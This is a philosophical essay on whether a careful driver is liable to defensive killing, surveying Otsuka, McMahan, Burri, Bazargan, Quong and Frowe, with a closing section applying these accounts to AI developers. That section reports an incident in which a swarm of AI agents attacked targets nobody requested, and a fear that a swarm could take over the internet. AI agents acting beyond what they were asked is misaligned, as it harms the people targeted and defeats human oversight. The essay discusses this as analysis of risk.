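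The fourth is the hardest to satisfy without giving up the original argument. Economists argue that people do too much of a risky activity if others bear the losses it causes, which is some reason to make drivers bear them. Burri notes that doing so would also reduce welfare in some ways. Following an argument of Lazar's, she suggests that people might start to carry weapons to defend themselves against threats from ordinary activities. We would have to estimate and compare all these effects. Even if the comparison favoured making drivers bear the losses, the driver would be liable because the rule was useful, and her choice would no longer be enough to explain her liability.

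### The pedestrian's own choice

Lazar had already questioned whether the driver was the only one who made a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2009 that the pedestrian could foresee that a car might go out of control near him when he decided to walk by the road. On this argument, both are responsible for the fact that one of them must die, and it is unclear why the driver should bear the whole loss when they could toss a coin. Ferzan and Tadros have raised similar doubts.

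Bazargan answers by imagining the driver passing through a very poor village where cars rarely appear. There are far more villagers than cars, so her chance of hitting somebody is much greater than any one villager's chance of being hit. To use invented figures, if 1,000 villagers are equally exposed and her trip has a one in a million chance of killing one of them, each villager's chance of dying is one in a billion. Bazargan stipulates that the driver's risk is large enough to make her responsible and that the villagers' risk is too small to make them responsible. The villager she is about to hit has done nothing that counts as taking a risk, so the driver alone is responsible.

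As stated, the reply depends on a numerical threshold, which Burri has given good reasons to distrust. It works better in her terms, as a claim about precautions. Someone who walks beside a busy road has to watch for traffic, but a villager who lives where there is hardly any traffic has no special precautions to take. Driving requires precautions everywhere. This version does not depend on exactly how small the villager's risk is.

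The village example works as a reply to Lazar only where the victim did nothing that called for care, and most pedestrians live among cars. Bazargan accepts that some victims are partly responsible for what happens to them. He imagines an adult who crosses a street she knows is dangerous because she wants an ice cream, and a man who knows he looks exactly like a murderer on the loose but calls at a stranger's house in the middle of the night. Bazargan thinks that a third party may not kill the driver or the resident on such a victim's behalf, even if the driver or the resident is slightly more responsible than the victim. This is less severe than McMahan's view, on which a slight difference in responsibility can decide who should bear a harm that can't be divided.

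A defender of McMahan's view can say that exposing yourself to a danger is different from exposing others to it. A woman who walks home through a rough district at night has not given a mugger permission to rob her. But the mugger should bear the cost because he is guilty, and the driver is not. The distinction does show that the pedestrian has not agreed to die, and it gives him some advantage over the driver. Whether that advantage is enough to justify killing the driver depends on how weighty her responsibility is.

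### How much a small responsibility can justify

Lazar's other objection was that the driver's responsibility is too slight to override the constraint on killing. In his 2010 essay, he explains how McMahan tries to answer it. McMahan starts with a presumption against killing anyone and allows a moral difference between the two parties to override it. According to Lazar, McMahan concedes that killing someone who is only minimally responsible looks disproportionate at first, since we would ordinarily treat only the culpable so harshly. McMahan replies that liability comes in degrees, and that defenders must treat less responsible people more gently.

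Lazar illustrates this with a man who is trying to steal a woman's precious vase. Breaking a bottle over his head or tackling him would be certain to stop him. Tackling would hurt him less than the bottle, but it would leave her bruised. Kicking his shins would hurt him least, but it might fail. She may use the bottle if he is culpable. If he is responsible but blameless, she should kick his shins, or perhaps tackle him and accept the bruises.

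This is a sensible way to treat blameless people when the defender can choose between methods, but the pedestrian can only kill the driver or die. Her lack of fault therefore makes no practical difference to what he may do to her, and she is as liable to be killed as a murderer would be. McMahan's appeal to degrees thus answers Lazar's objection only where the objection was least pressing.

Lazar also applies the point to war. In a modern state, especially a liberal democracy, almost everybody contributes a little to what the government does and bears some responsibility for it. If minimal responsibility is enough to make a person liable to be killed, few people besides children are exempt when their country fights an unjust war. If it is not enough, many soldiers on the unjust side are not liable either, because deception or pressure has reduced their responsibility, and their opponents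 cannot tell which ones. Lazar argues that McMahan must therefore either allow the killing of many more civilians or accept a form of pacifism in practice.

McMahan could try to protect civilians by saying that each contributes too little to the war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that makes this argument harder to defend. A murderer is holding his victim down in a bathtub and offers twenty dollars to anyone who will help. Each of 110 people pours in a litre of water, although 100 litres are enough to drown the victim. No single helper makes any difference, yet it seems permissible for the victim to kill at least one of them if she must to escape.

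If a tiny contribution can make these helpers liable, the smallness of a taxpayer's contribution does not seem to protect him. He may be protected instead by being barely responsible, but the driver is barely responsible too, so she would have a similar claim to protection. The comparison is not conclusive, because the helpers are culpable, and McMahan can say that a person whose responsibility is slight must play a greater causal role to be liable. The driver, who is about to kill someone with her own car, plays a much greater causal role than a taxpayer. But this reply makes her liability depend partly on what she is about to cause, and the responsibility account was meant to explain liability without giving causation that much importance.

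### Enforcing rights instead of distributing harm

In *Defensive Liability*, Burri (2021) argues that basing liability on distributive justice was a mistake. Phillip Montague seems to have introduced the idea in 1981, when he argued that bad things should happen to people who behave badly, and that the person at fault for a forced choice between lives should therefore be the one to die. McMahan kept the framework but replaced desert with responsibility. Burri objects that distributive justice depends on facts about the whole society and people's whole lives, while liability is a local matter between the people involved.

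She imagines that the pedestrian is 85 and has had a life full of opportunities, while the driver is 30 and has only just begun to escape the effects of a severely disadvantaged upbringing. Luck egalitarians have a reason to equalise opportunities, so it may be more just if the pedestrian dies. Yet it would be strange to compare their childhoods to decide whether the pedestrian may defend himself. She also imagines a woman who is planting vegetables when a passer-by picks a quarrel and runs at her with his fists raised. The woman may have done terrible things and deserve worse than he does, but he is still the one who loses some of his rights by attacking her.

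A defender could reply that these examples assume everything else is equal. Burri answers that when a story leaves something out, we normally assume what is usual, and equal opportunity is not usual. A better reply would use a narrower idea of fairness. Friends who divide a restaurant bill by what each ordered do not ask who had the happier childhood, and perhaps the driver and the pedestrian should settle a single harm in the same way. Liability would then depend again on the particular case rather than on their whole lives. But the responsibility account would lose the support of luck egalitarianism, which concerns how well people's lives go overall, and a defender would have to justify the narrower principle separately.

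Burri proposes treating liability as part of how we enforce rights. A right not to be killed includes permission to do certain things to prevent its violation. Someone who is about to violate it loses some of her own rights against harm, so the victim may use force against her. On this view, threatening to violate a right is both necessary and sufficient for liability. Thomson held a view of this kind, and Quong now does too.

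The proposal does not by itself refute the responsibility account. One could say that only a responsible choice can violate a right. A dog that bites you, for example, does not violate your rights. The disagreement about the driver is then about whether she is violating the pedestrian's right. If violating a right requires no agency, victims are well protected, but people can lose their own rights through events beyond their control. Requiring culpability gives people much more control over whether they keep their rights, but it protects victims less.

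Burri thinks that we owe anyone who loses her protection an explanation she can accept. We can tell a culpable attacker that he lost it by doing what he knew, or should have known, he must not do. We have no such explanation for the falling person. If her victim dies because he may not kill her, he has suffered terrible luck too, but nobody has lowered his moral status. Burri finds the explanation we could give the driver only slightly better than the one we could give the falling person, because although the driver knew that driving was risky, there was no clear sense in which she ought to have avoided it.

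In 2020 Burri suggested that culpability was the most plausible basis for liability, because it gives the same answer in just and unjust societies. In 2021 she prefers a slightly different test, under which a person is liable if and only if she acts impermissibly, in light of either her evidence or her beliefs, and her action threatens objectively unjustified harm. The two tests differ when someone has a full excuse. If a maniac holds a gun to a man's head and orders him to kill a stranger, we may be unable to blame the man for obeying. But he knows that he is acting wrongly, so Burri thinks he has no objection to being stopped by force. Neither the driver nor the mistaken resident acts wrongly in light of her evidence or beliefs, so neither is liable under this test.

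Burri's demand for control is attractive but may be too strict. People often give up rights by acting permissibly, for example when they sell a house or make a promise, and nobody thinks that having no duty to refrain means they lacked control. Burri can reply that the seller knows what she is giving up, while the driver does not know that she is giving up anything. The responsibility account would be easier to justify to the driver if she knew.

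The test also has a serious drawback. In a case of Quong's, a totalitarian regime deceives a group of young soldiers so skilfully that they are justified in believing that the regime is good and under attack. It orders them to shell a neighbouring village, which it describes as a terrorist camp but where only innocent civilians live. A neutral peacekeeping force can save the villagers only by killing the soldiers. On Burri's test the soldiers are not liable, and she says that the peacekeepers must not interfere. She finds this counterintuitive but is willing to accept it. The peacekeepers might still have a lesser-evil justification if there were many more villagers than soldiers, but not if there were only one of each.

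Quong's own enforcement view avoids this result, because the soldiers treat the villagers as lacking rights they in fact have, while the driver treats nobody that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Clark objected in 2026 that this view is too narrow, since a mistake about whether one's action endangers anyone can also make a person liable. Suppose a man fires at a target after carefully checking that nobody is behind it, but a child is hiding there. He has made no mistake about the child's rights. If he is liable anyway, it is much less clear that the driver is not liable.

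### Which objections survive

The foreseeability dilemma is no longer a serious threat, because defenders of the responsibility account can use Burri's own definition to distinguish driving from switching on a light. Lazar's point about the pedestrian still holds for adults who live among cars and accept the same dangers, but it does little to help the driver against the villager or the child in the front yard. His objection that the driver's responsibility is too slight is harder to assess. McMahan has not shown that such a small difference in responsibility can outweigh the constraint on killing, and people's intuitions about the driver are too weak to settle the matter.

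Burri's argument about the two sets of rules is the strongest objection, because it applies even in a perfectly just society. We can't tell what a person staked just from knowing that she chose to gamble, and the two sides disagree about whether the driver staked her right to life. Defenders of the responsibility account can appeal to the pedestrian's rights to settle this. But they would then have to explain why a permissible choice with a tiny risk is enough to violate those rights, and they could no longer rely on Gordon-Solmon's appeal to fairness to do so.

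Otsuka claims only that it is *not unfair* if the resident loses her immunity, which does not require luck egalitarianism to prefer one rule over another. This claim is still vulnerable to Ferzan's objection, because the resident had no acceptable alternative. If the man at her door may kill her, as most people believe, the better explanation is probably that she was about to kill someone who had done nothing to lose his rights and that, unlike the falling person, she was in control of her actions.

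## Partial liability, and permission without liability

Bazargan and Quong both think that the pedestrian may kill the driver even though she is not liable to be killed. Bazargan thinks she is liable to some lesser harm, while Quong thinks she is not liable to any. Each therefore has to justify killing someone who still has her right to life, when doing so saves only one other person.

### Liability in proportion to responsibility

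Bazargan rejects what he calls the *simple account*, on which the person more responsible for an unjust threat is liable to suffer as much harm as she threatens, if nothing less will protect her victim. He names Otsuka as one of its defenders. In 2016 Bazargan called the account "draconian" because, when only killing will stop the threat, it lets the victim ignore how responsible the other person is, as long as that person is responsible at all.

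On his own *complex account*, her responsibility sets an upper limit:

greatest harm she is liable to = harm she threatens × her share of responsibility

A fully culpable attacker has a share of 100% and the falling person has a share of zero. The necessity requirement can reduce the driver's liability below the limit. If a painful pinch would stop her, she is liable only to the pinch. If only killing her would stop her, but death exceeds the limit, she is not liable to be killed.

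We can use a hypothetical example to see how much of the harm this leaves unjustified. Suppose that the driver and the pedestrian would each otherwise live another 60 years, and that we measure the harm of death by the years lost. If the driver is 10% responsible, she is liable to a harm as bad as losing six years of life. Killing her would deprive her of 60 years, so the equivalent of 54 years still needs a justification.

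In Bazargan's own illustration, the pedestrian may do more harm to the driver. He treats a driver who is 5% responsible as liable to the same harm as someone who is culpably about to inflict a harm 5% as bad as death, such as a broken wrist. A defender may do more harm to a culpable attacker than the attacker threatens to do, so Bazargan assumes for the sake of argument that full culpability multiplies liability by ten. The driver is then liable to half the harm of death, or 30 years.

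These figures don't fit together well. Bazargan stipulates that minimally responsible agents are between 5% and 10% responsible, but at 10% the same multiplier would make the driver liable to be killed, which he denies. He offers the numbers only as illustrations and says the account could be stated without them, as the claim that less responsible people are liable to less severe harm. But we can't tell from that claim alone whether the driver is liable only to harms less severe than death.

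The limit also rises with the number of people in danger. Bazargan imagines a woman who transports volatile materials by road. She takes all reasonable precautions, but the load explodes and threatens 20 lives. If she is 5% responsible, her share comes to one death, so she is liable to be killed. Bazargan finds this plausible, though he expects Ferzan and Rodin to disagree. With his multiplier of ten, two people in danger would be enough, so a careful driver might be liable to be killed if she threatens two pedestrians but not if she threatens one.

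### Whether killing her can be the lesser evil

Bazargan needs what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a *combined justification*. The driver is liable to only part of the harm of being killed, and a lesser-evil justification has to cover the rest.

At first sight, a lesser-evil justification cannot cover the harm to which the driver is not liable. In the example with 10% responsibility, the pedestrian prevents a loss of 60 years by inflicting 54 years' worth of such harm, whereas turning the trolley saves five lives for one. Bazargan supposes that a lesser-evil justification for intentional killing requires saving ten times as much as one destroys. The pedestrian would then need to have 540 years left to live. On Bazargan's own figures, where the driver is not liable to 30 years of the harm, the pedestrian would need 300, or 150 even if we halve the multiplier.

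Bazargan responds that we should discount the extra harm to the driver when we compare it with the harm to the pedestrian. One of them has to suffer a great harm that neither is liable to suffer. The driver is partly responsible for this and the pedestrian is not, so it is fairer for the driver to suffer the harm. On the simple account, the same reasoning makes the driver liable to be killed. Bazargan uses it only to weigh the two harms, so he can say that she still has her right to life when the pedestrian kills her.

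This looks like counting the driver's responsibility twice, once to set how much harm she is liable to and again to discount any harm beyond that. Bazargan replies that the two uses relate to different complaints. Whichever of the two dies suffers more harm than they are liable to, which is unfair in absolute terms. If the pedestrian dies, he can also complain that someone more responsible than he was escaped unharmed. The driver could not make that comparative complaint, so her death would be less unfair than his.

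The reply explains why the extra harm to the driver should be discounted, but Bazargan does not say by how much, and the discount would have to be very large. With the invented figures, the 54 years of extra harm can count as at most six, a ninth of their full weight, because ten times the discounted harm must not exceed the pedestrian's 60 years. On Bazargan's figures, the extra harm can count for at most a fifth of its full weight. It is surprising that a person who is 5% responsible should have four-fifths of the extra harm to her disregarded, leaving her with a right to life that protects her very little.

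Burri's objection to the argument about fairness was that a person's choice to take a risk does not determine which losses should follow from it. If that is right, it counts as much against using the driver's choice to discount her death as against using it to make her liable.

Even with the discount, Bazargan finds no justification for killing the driver when the victim is almost as responsible as she is. He takes a similar view of a paramedic whose ambulance goes out of control on the way to a suspected heart attack and is about to hit a child in a front yard. The patient turns out to have heartburn, so nobody else will die if someone kills the paramedic. Bazargan still thinks there is no impartial justification for killing her, because people are better off with ambulances and so, at least hypothetically, accept their risks. He does not extend this to private driving, because he doubts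 that it does enough good to outweigh the harm and thinks public transport could serve the same purposes more safely.

The child would have agreed to ambulances if anyone had asked her, but that is an odd reason to hold her partly responsible for her own danger. A simpler explanation, close to Otsuka's suggestion about roles, would be that the paramedic was doing a job everybody wants done. That explanation would not support Bazargan's claim that the paramedic and her victim are too nearly equal in responsibility.

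### Several drivers at once

Suppose several conscientious drivers independently lose control of their cars, and each will kill the same pedestrian unless he kills that driver. Bazargan says virtually everyone, including defenders of the responsibility account, thinks the pedestrian may not kill them all.

It is difficult to explain why the pedestrian may not kill any number of drivers in self-defence. If each driver is liable to be killed, killing her is proportionate when we compare her alone with the pedestrian, and Frances Kamm argues that if no such one-to-one comparison reveals a disproportionate harm, there is none. The same puzzle arises for murderers, though fewer people mind the conclusion that a victim may kill any number of them.

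Bazargan's account sets a limit because each killing infringes a right and the infringements add up. The table continues the example with 10% responsibility and adds a made-up discount of 90%.

| Invented figures, in years of life | One driver | Two drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm beyond what they are liable to | 54 | 108 |
| The same harm after the discount | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Loss that killing them must prevent (ten times as much) | 54 | 108 |
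| Loss that it does prevent | 60 | 60 |
| Whether the pedestrian may kill | Yes | No |

The exact limit depends on the discount. At 95%, he could kill two drivers but not three. However, any discount short of 100% produces some limit, which the simple account does not seem to do.

McMahan thinks that if the harm could be divided, the driver should bear only a small share and everyone else should share the rest. Because it cannot be divided, she bears all of it, which leaves what he calls a "residual injustice". When the pedestrian kills several drivers, these injustices add up and may eventually outweigh his claim to be saved.

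Bazargan calls this ingenious but thinks McMahan is not entitled to it. Killing someone who is liable to be killed does not wrong them. If bad luck can make the driver liable, it cannot also show that we treated her unjustly. In his words, she may have "a basis for complaint against the gods, but not against us".

This is too quick, because an outcome can be bad without wronging anyone, and a person's death is still bad even if she is liable to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Rodin and Patrick Tomlin both hold that the badness of many killings can outweigh the justification for each of them. McMahan could say the same and drop the word "injustice", but he would still have to explain why the deaths of blameless drivers count for more than those of murderers, since only the drivers' deaths are supposed to add up quickly. Kerah Gordon-Solmon avoids the puzzle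 by denying that every one of several attackers is liable, and McMahan proposed a separate limit in 2017 on how many people one may kill.

Compensation raises a related difficulty for McMahan. He agrees with Bazargan that someone owes the dead driver's estate compensation for the harm she suffered beyond her fair share. But he also thinks she was liable to be killed, so he has to accept that a person can have a claim to compensation for a harm to which she was liable. Bazargan avoids this difficulty because he thinks most of the harm infringed her rights.

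A sliding scale must not set its limits too low when people act together. If 20 people conspire to push a boulder onto someone, it would be absurd to divide the responsibility by 20 and conclude that the victim may kill none of them. Bazargan answers that people who cooperate are responsible for one another's contributions, so each can be fully responsible for the death. The drivers have no common plan, and each is responsible only for her own car.

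### Quong's moral status account

Quong thinks that how much harm an attacker is liable to depends on how important a right he threatens. He does not make liability depend on how blameworthy the attacker is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of two muggers, Dave and Eric, who threaten their victims with the same violence. Dave has no excuse, while Eric is under mild pressure from other people. Quong finds it hard to believe that Dave's victim may hurt him more than Eric's victim may hurt Eric.

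He also has an example that seems to refute any scale like Bazargan's. Carl threatens to break Albert's legs unless Albert cuts off Betty's. Albert is not fully culpable. If a fully culpable attacker would be liable to be killed, and less culpable people are liable to less, Betty apparently may not kill Albert even to save her legs. Bazargan replies that a fully culpable attacker could be liable to fates worse than death, so Albert can be liable to less than Carl and still be liable to be killed. This reply deals with Albert, who is highly culpable, but it does not make smaller differences, like the one between Dave and Eric, more plausible. Christie nevertheless argues in *Mortal Mistakes* that Quong has no good grounds for rejecting culpability.

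Quong holds that responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for liability. The agent must also treat someone as lacking a right that he has, as the mistaken resident does when she assumes that the man at her door has lost his right to life.

The driver makes no such assumption, because Quong thinks the practice of careful driving can be justified to everyone it endangers. Its risks do not fall mainly on particular groups, its harms are side effects, and its benefits are large and widely shared. People who have never owned a car still take buses, receive deliveries and live in an economy that depends on lorries. In 2012, as Burri notes, Quong still assumed that an account of liability should fit our ideas about justice. By 2020 he had dropped that defence of his account and based liability on respect for rights.

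Otsuka's main objection, that we cannot reasonably demand that the resident wait for an apparent murderer to kill her, counts against this contrast. He has two further objections. One is to Quong's remark that the resident could hardly complain if the twin had to break her arms to survive. Otsuka answers that the driver could not complain about a broken arm either, since breaking one blameless person's arm to save another's life is the lesser evil. So the remark does not show that the resident and the driver differ.

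Otsuka also objects to Quong's argument about control. Quong says that people should lose their rights only through what they actually do, because this gives them control over those rights, so the twin cannot lose his by looking like his brother. Otsuka replies that we ultimately care about control over our lives, and that we have less of it if we start with fewer rights. If a pedestrian never had a right against careful drivers, control over his other rights does little to protect him from an oncoming car.

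### Frowe's and Clark's criticisms

Frowe argued in 2022 that Quong counts the risks of each particular trip but the benefits of driving in general. If the road is icy, a driver has to consider the risk of this journey and cannot defend it by saying that driving is usually safe. Yet Quong lets her defend a trip to the cinema by citing the benefits of buses and deliveries, which her trip does nothing to provide.

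Frowe compares two people who switch on lights. A surgeon needs light to save a patient's life, but because of a damaged power station there is a one in a hundred chance that the switch will give someone else moderate burns. Saving the patient may justify that risk. That justification doesn't extend to a man who comes home and wants to see his hallway just because he is also flipping a switch. Frowe also thinks that a driver, a horse rider and a hunter are equally justified if each has a one in 100,000 chance of killing a passer-by and expects an equally pleasant afternoon, even if only driving is a practice that benefits nearly everyone. She adds that Quong will have trouble explaining why people may play frisbee in a park, since hardly anyone but the players benefits.

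This is a strong objection to Quong's explanation of why the driver may drive, but it does not show that she is liable. To show that, Frowe separates two rights, where Quong thinks the pedestrian either has both or lacks both. The pedestrian may have no right that the driver stay at home, but he can still have a right that she not kill him. Frowe thinks that people may impose small risks for their own benefit only if they are willing to bear the loss when something goes wrong, and that they may not use force to make the victim bear it. If Bobby's brakes fail through no fault of his and his car hits Alice's fence, he should pay for the fence. If Alice can save the fence by damaging his car, she may do so.

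Quong objected that defensive force is a poor way to make risk-takers bear the burden of their risks, because many victims cannot defend themselves. Frowe replies that these victims can claim compensation when defence fails. This works for fences and broken legs, but nobody can compensate a dead pedestrian, and few pedestrians have the means to stop a car. Frowe's condition that risk-takers be willing to bear the burden also seems very demanding. A driver who would do anything to survive, including shooting a pedestrian who was about to blow up her car, does not meet it. Most drivers are probably like her, so if Frowe is right, they may be wrong to drive even to the cinema.

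David Clark's criticisms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, concern the other half of Quong's account. Clark discusses mistakes about whether anyone is in danger, and also a case that is harder for Quong, in which a person wrongly believes that she has a lesser-evil justification. An onlooker turns a trolley towards a workman to save five people, but the five are dummies in overalls. She believes that the workman has a right to life but that five lives outweigh it. So Quong cannot hold her liable, even though her deliberate act is about to kill the workman for nothing.

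Clark's last criticism is that, on the most plausible understanding of treating someone as if he lacks rights, Quong's idea supports Thomson's causal account better than it supports Quong's own. If an agent treats a man as lacking a right whenever she does to him what only a man without that right should suffer, her beliefs no longer matter, and the driver treats the pedestrian that way when her car hits him. To avoid this result, Quong has to look at how the agent's action is justified on her evidence. But then he needs an independent reason to think that a reasonable mistake in that justification is worse than a reasonable mistake about a car.

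### Giving one's own life extra weight

Quong thinks the pedestrian may act in self-defence because people have an *agent-relative prerogative*, a permission to give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would.

Philosophers first used the idea of a prerogative to explain why nobody has to ruin himself to help strangers. Samuel Scheffler gave it its usual form in 1982. Shelly Kagan objected in 1989 that if people may give their own interests extra weight when deciding whether to help, it is hard to see why they may not do the same when deciding whether to harm. He meant this as a reason to reject prerogatives, but Quong and several others accept that they can extend to harming. Harming is harder to justify than failing to help, but they think the extra weight a person may give his own life can be enough to justify it when that life is at stake.

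The prerogative permits the pedestrian to kill the driver even if the driver is not liable. It also permits victims to kill the falling person and the man with the rigged phone, which fits the common conviction that a victim may save himself from them. It is consistent with Otsuka's claim that the falling person keeps her right to life, but not with his conclusion that a victim may not kill her.

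The driver may also give preference to her own life, so if she has a pistol and sees the pedestrian reach for his grenade, she may shoot him. Each may try to kill the other, even though each would infringe a right that the other still has. Who survives then depends on who is quicker or better armed, which makes Burri's proposal to toss a coin look rather attractive.

Bazargan also thinks that the driver may be free to fight back, but for a different reason. Killing her is justified as the lesser evil, so it infringes her right to life. If people may resist justified infringements of their rights, which he finds arguable, she may resist this one. In his view, more has to be at stake to require an innocent person to let others kill her than to permit them to kill her, and still more to require her to kill herself. Frowe would reject this, because she holds that people are typically required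 to act on lesser-evil justifications for defending others, and that morality cannot require someone to save a life while permitting another person to stop her.

The two views differ more sharply about outsiders. Bazargan's justification is impartial, so anybody may throw the grenade, and in some cases somebody must. On Quong's view, a stranger with the only grenade may not throw it, because his own life is not at stake and he has no reason to prefer the pedestrian's. He may not help the driver either. The pedestrian's mother might be allowed to throw the grenade, because people may also give extra weight to those they love. Seth Lazar develops this idea by arguing that our duties to people close to us affect what counts as the lesser evil when we defend them. Philosophers also dispute whether the pedestrian could pass his own permission to a stranger.

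Many people will accept that strangers must keep out of a fight between two blameless people. The permission's implications for bystanders are harder to accept. If the pedestrian may give his own life more weight, he could apparently grab someone as a shield, trample a person who blocks his escape or, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, eat a baby to avoid starving.

In an interview for the Carnegie Council, Quong said that the prerogative on its own would be "far too permissive", so he restricts it by forbidding people to use others merely as a means. This rules out the shield and baby cases. He also counts taking the space a person occupies as a way of using him, which rules out killing someone to take his refuge. The restriction doesn't protect the driver or the falling person, because killing them doesn't involve using them or the space they occupy.

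It is not clear that the restriction can explain all the cases it needs to. In Otsuka's case of the bystander near the track, your bomb destroys the trolley and kills her as a side effect. You do not need her body or the ground she is standing on. If you may not throw the bomb, the reason is apparently not that you would be using her, unless a blast uses someone's space by passing through it. The restriction may also depend on who owns what. *The scope of the means principle* (2021) questions Quong's extension of the restriction to people's rightfully owned property and denies that we can settle questions of distributive justice before we ask whom we may harm in self-defence.

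In *Help!*, Frowe rejects the prerogative itself. On her account, a person need not sacrifice herself for strangers because her duty to use herself as a means to their benefit is limited, not because she may care more about her own interests. If she is right, the fact that nobody has to die to save a stranger does not support the claim that a person may kill a stranger to save himself. Quong would then need another argument that the pedestrian may kill a driver who is not liable.

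The table shows how the main accounts treat the conscientious driver when killing her is the only way to save the pedestrian. "Others" means people with no special tie to the driver or the pedestrian.

| Account | Is she liable to be killed? | May the pedestrian kill her? | May others kill her? | May she fight back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal account (Thomson) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Responsibility account (Otsuka, McMahan) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
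| Bearing the costs of one's own risks (Frowe) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complex account (Bazargan) | No, only to a lesser harm | Yes, as the lesser evil | Yes, as the lesser evil | Yes, if people may resist justified infringements of their rights |
| Moral status account with a prerogative (Quong) | No | Yes, by preferring his own life | No | Yes, by preferring her own life |
| Culpability account (Ferzan) | No | Only with a further justification | Only with a further justification | Only if he is culpable, or with a further justification |

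## What the accounts imply for AI developers who act in good faith

The conscientious driver endangers one pedestrian in the next few seconds, whereas the people who build the most capable AI systems may be endangering everyone over many years. Many of these developers sincerely believe that the benefits justify the risk. Philosophers do not appear to have published anything on whether such developers could be liable to defensive harm. Otsuka's cases involve one person who is about to kill another, and he does not apply his argument to AI. Any verdict about developers is therefore an inference from the theories, and their proponents might reject it. The most secure inference is that none of the accounts would permit violence against AI developers, whatever it implies about their liability.

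### Responsibility for risk in self-driving cars

In the closest published argument, *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen asks how programmers should set a car to behave when it is bound to hit someone. Kauppinen thinks responsibility for the danger can matter more than doing as little harm as possible. In one case, three students racing home jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver cannot brake in time and can only hit them or swerve on to the footpath, where a man is walking. Kauppinen thinks she must not swerve, even though three people may die instead of one, because the students' recklessness created the danger.

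He reverses the verdict when the three are marathon runners who followed misleading signs onto an open road. They had no way of knowing the road was open, so they are in the same position as the man with the rigged phone, and the driver should endanger one person rather than three.

Kauppinen holds that a person is at least minimally responsible for such a situation if she acted voluntarily, was in a position to know that her action carried a non-negligible risk of creating it, and could have done something else without an unreasonable burden on herself or others. Whether a risk is negligible depends on the size of the possible harm as well as its probability, so even a minute chance of a nuclear meltdown is not negligible. If the same is true of AI, a developer could be responsible for the risk of a catastrophe even if she is right that it is very unlikely.

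Kauppinen applies these conditions to the owner of a well-maintained self-driving car. A freak failure sends the car towards a woman sunbathing in a park, and its computer can either let it hit her or steer it into a ravine with the owner inside. The owner did nothing wrong, but he chose to use a machine that might fail this way, so Kauppinen thinks the car should put most of the risk on him. Because the owner's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the car might choose at random, with perhaps a four in five chance of endangering the owner and a one in five chance of endangering the woman.

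This is a view about who should bear a harm that has become unavoidable. Kauppinen separates it from the question of defensive force, and he suggests, contrary to McMahan, that such a careful driver may not be liable to defensive harm at all. So someone could accept his view about crashes and still deny that the pedestrian may blow up the driver's car.

He also treats the programmer as a neutral third party who decides between the owner and the sunbather. That is questionable, because she works for a firm that put the car on the road knowing some of its cars would crash. She seems to meet his three conditions. But Kauppinen holds a person liable only if it is possible to shift the risk to her, and the programmer is nowhere near the ravine. Most AI developers are in her position. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, nobody can protect the patients by transferring the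 harm to the engineer who trained the model. A court can make the engineer's company pay, but that is a different kind of liability.

### What a developer knows about the danger

McMahan's driver knows only that cars occasionally kill people, whereas AI companies have published much more specific warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns of loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He also describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

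An engineer who has read such warnings meets Otsuka's condition of knowing that what she is doing is dangerous, and one who has not read them could easily have foreseen the danger, so neither can compare herself to the man with the rigged phone. But an engineer can know that a technology is dangerous without knowing what her own work will lead to. If she finds a cheaper way to train models, she can foresee that somebody may misuse one of them, but not who or how. In this respect she resembles Lazar's gunsmith more than the driver.

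Defenders of the responsibility account describe the driver as someone who lost a gamble. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks it is a mistake to see AI development as a gamble with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can make the risk very small by choosing well. If this is right, an AI disaster would be more like a crash that better maintenance would have prevented than a freak mechanical failure. Developers who can reduce the risk that much have a good defence if they do so, but a poor one otherwise.

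### Sincerity and due care

The driver can show that she took due care because licences, speed limits and brake inspections define drivers' duties reasonably well. AI developers have nothing comparable, although some have begun to take costly precautions. Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, an early stage in building it, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that it wanted better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment (getting the model to behave as its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay. The company has also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*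 (Rojas, 2026).

It is hard to say whether precautions like these are enough, since nobody has agreed on what would be enough. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors and the overall pace of development. A company still proposing the rules cannot yet defend itself by saying it followed them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposal but thinks even the best practice Anthropic is aiming for falls far short of what is needed.

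Developers are still obliged to take care when standards are unsettled. When a dangerous activity is new, the lack of an established routine is a reason to be more cautious.

Sincerity does not amount to due care either. A surgeon who honestly believes that she need not wash her hands is acting in good faith, but she is negligent. An engineer might likewise believe that a model is safe because she has not read test results that she ought to have read. She wishes nobody harm, but she is at fault for not finding out, so she is culpable and not a minimally responsible agent. An engineer who knows about a serious unsolved problem and helps to release the model anyway, to beat a competitor, may be reckless, however much good she hopes the model will do. Amodei accepts in his September essay that carelessness can take this form, writing that building AI "too fast is reckless". The companies and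 their critics disagree about what speed is too fast.

Due care may not be enough either. A developer could test a model as thoroughly as anyone knows how and still be wrong to train it, because the remaining risk is too great.

### Who bears the risk, and whether they accepted it

In Burri's society where everyone drives, the pedestrian also drives, so he imposes the same risk on the driver as she imposes on him. With AI, a small number of companies impose the risk, and the people exposed to it impose no comparable risk in return. Developers and their families would also suffer in a catastrophe, which is some evidence of the developers' sincerity but does not make the risk reciprocal. AI development therefore satisfies the unequal-risk condition, one of Burri's five for making risk-takers bear the losses, much more clearly than driving does.

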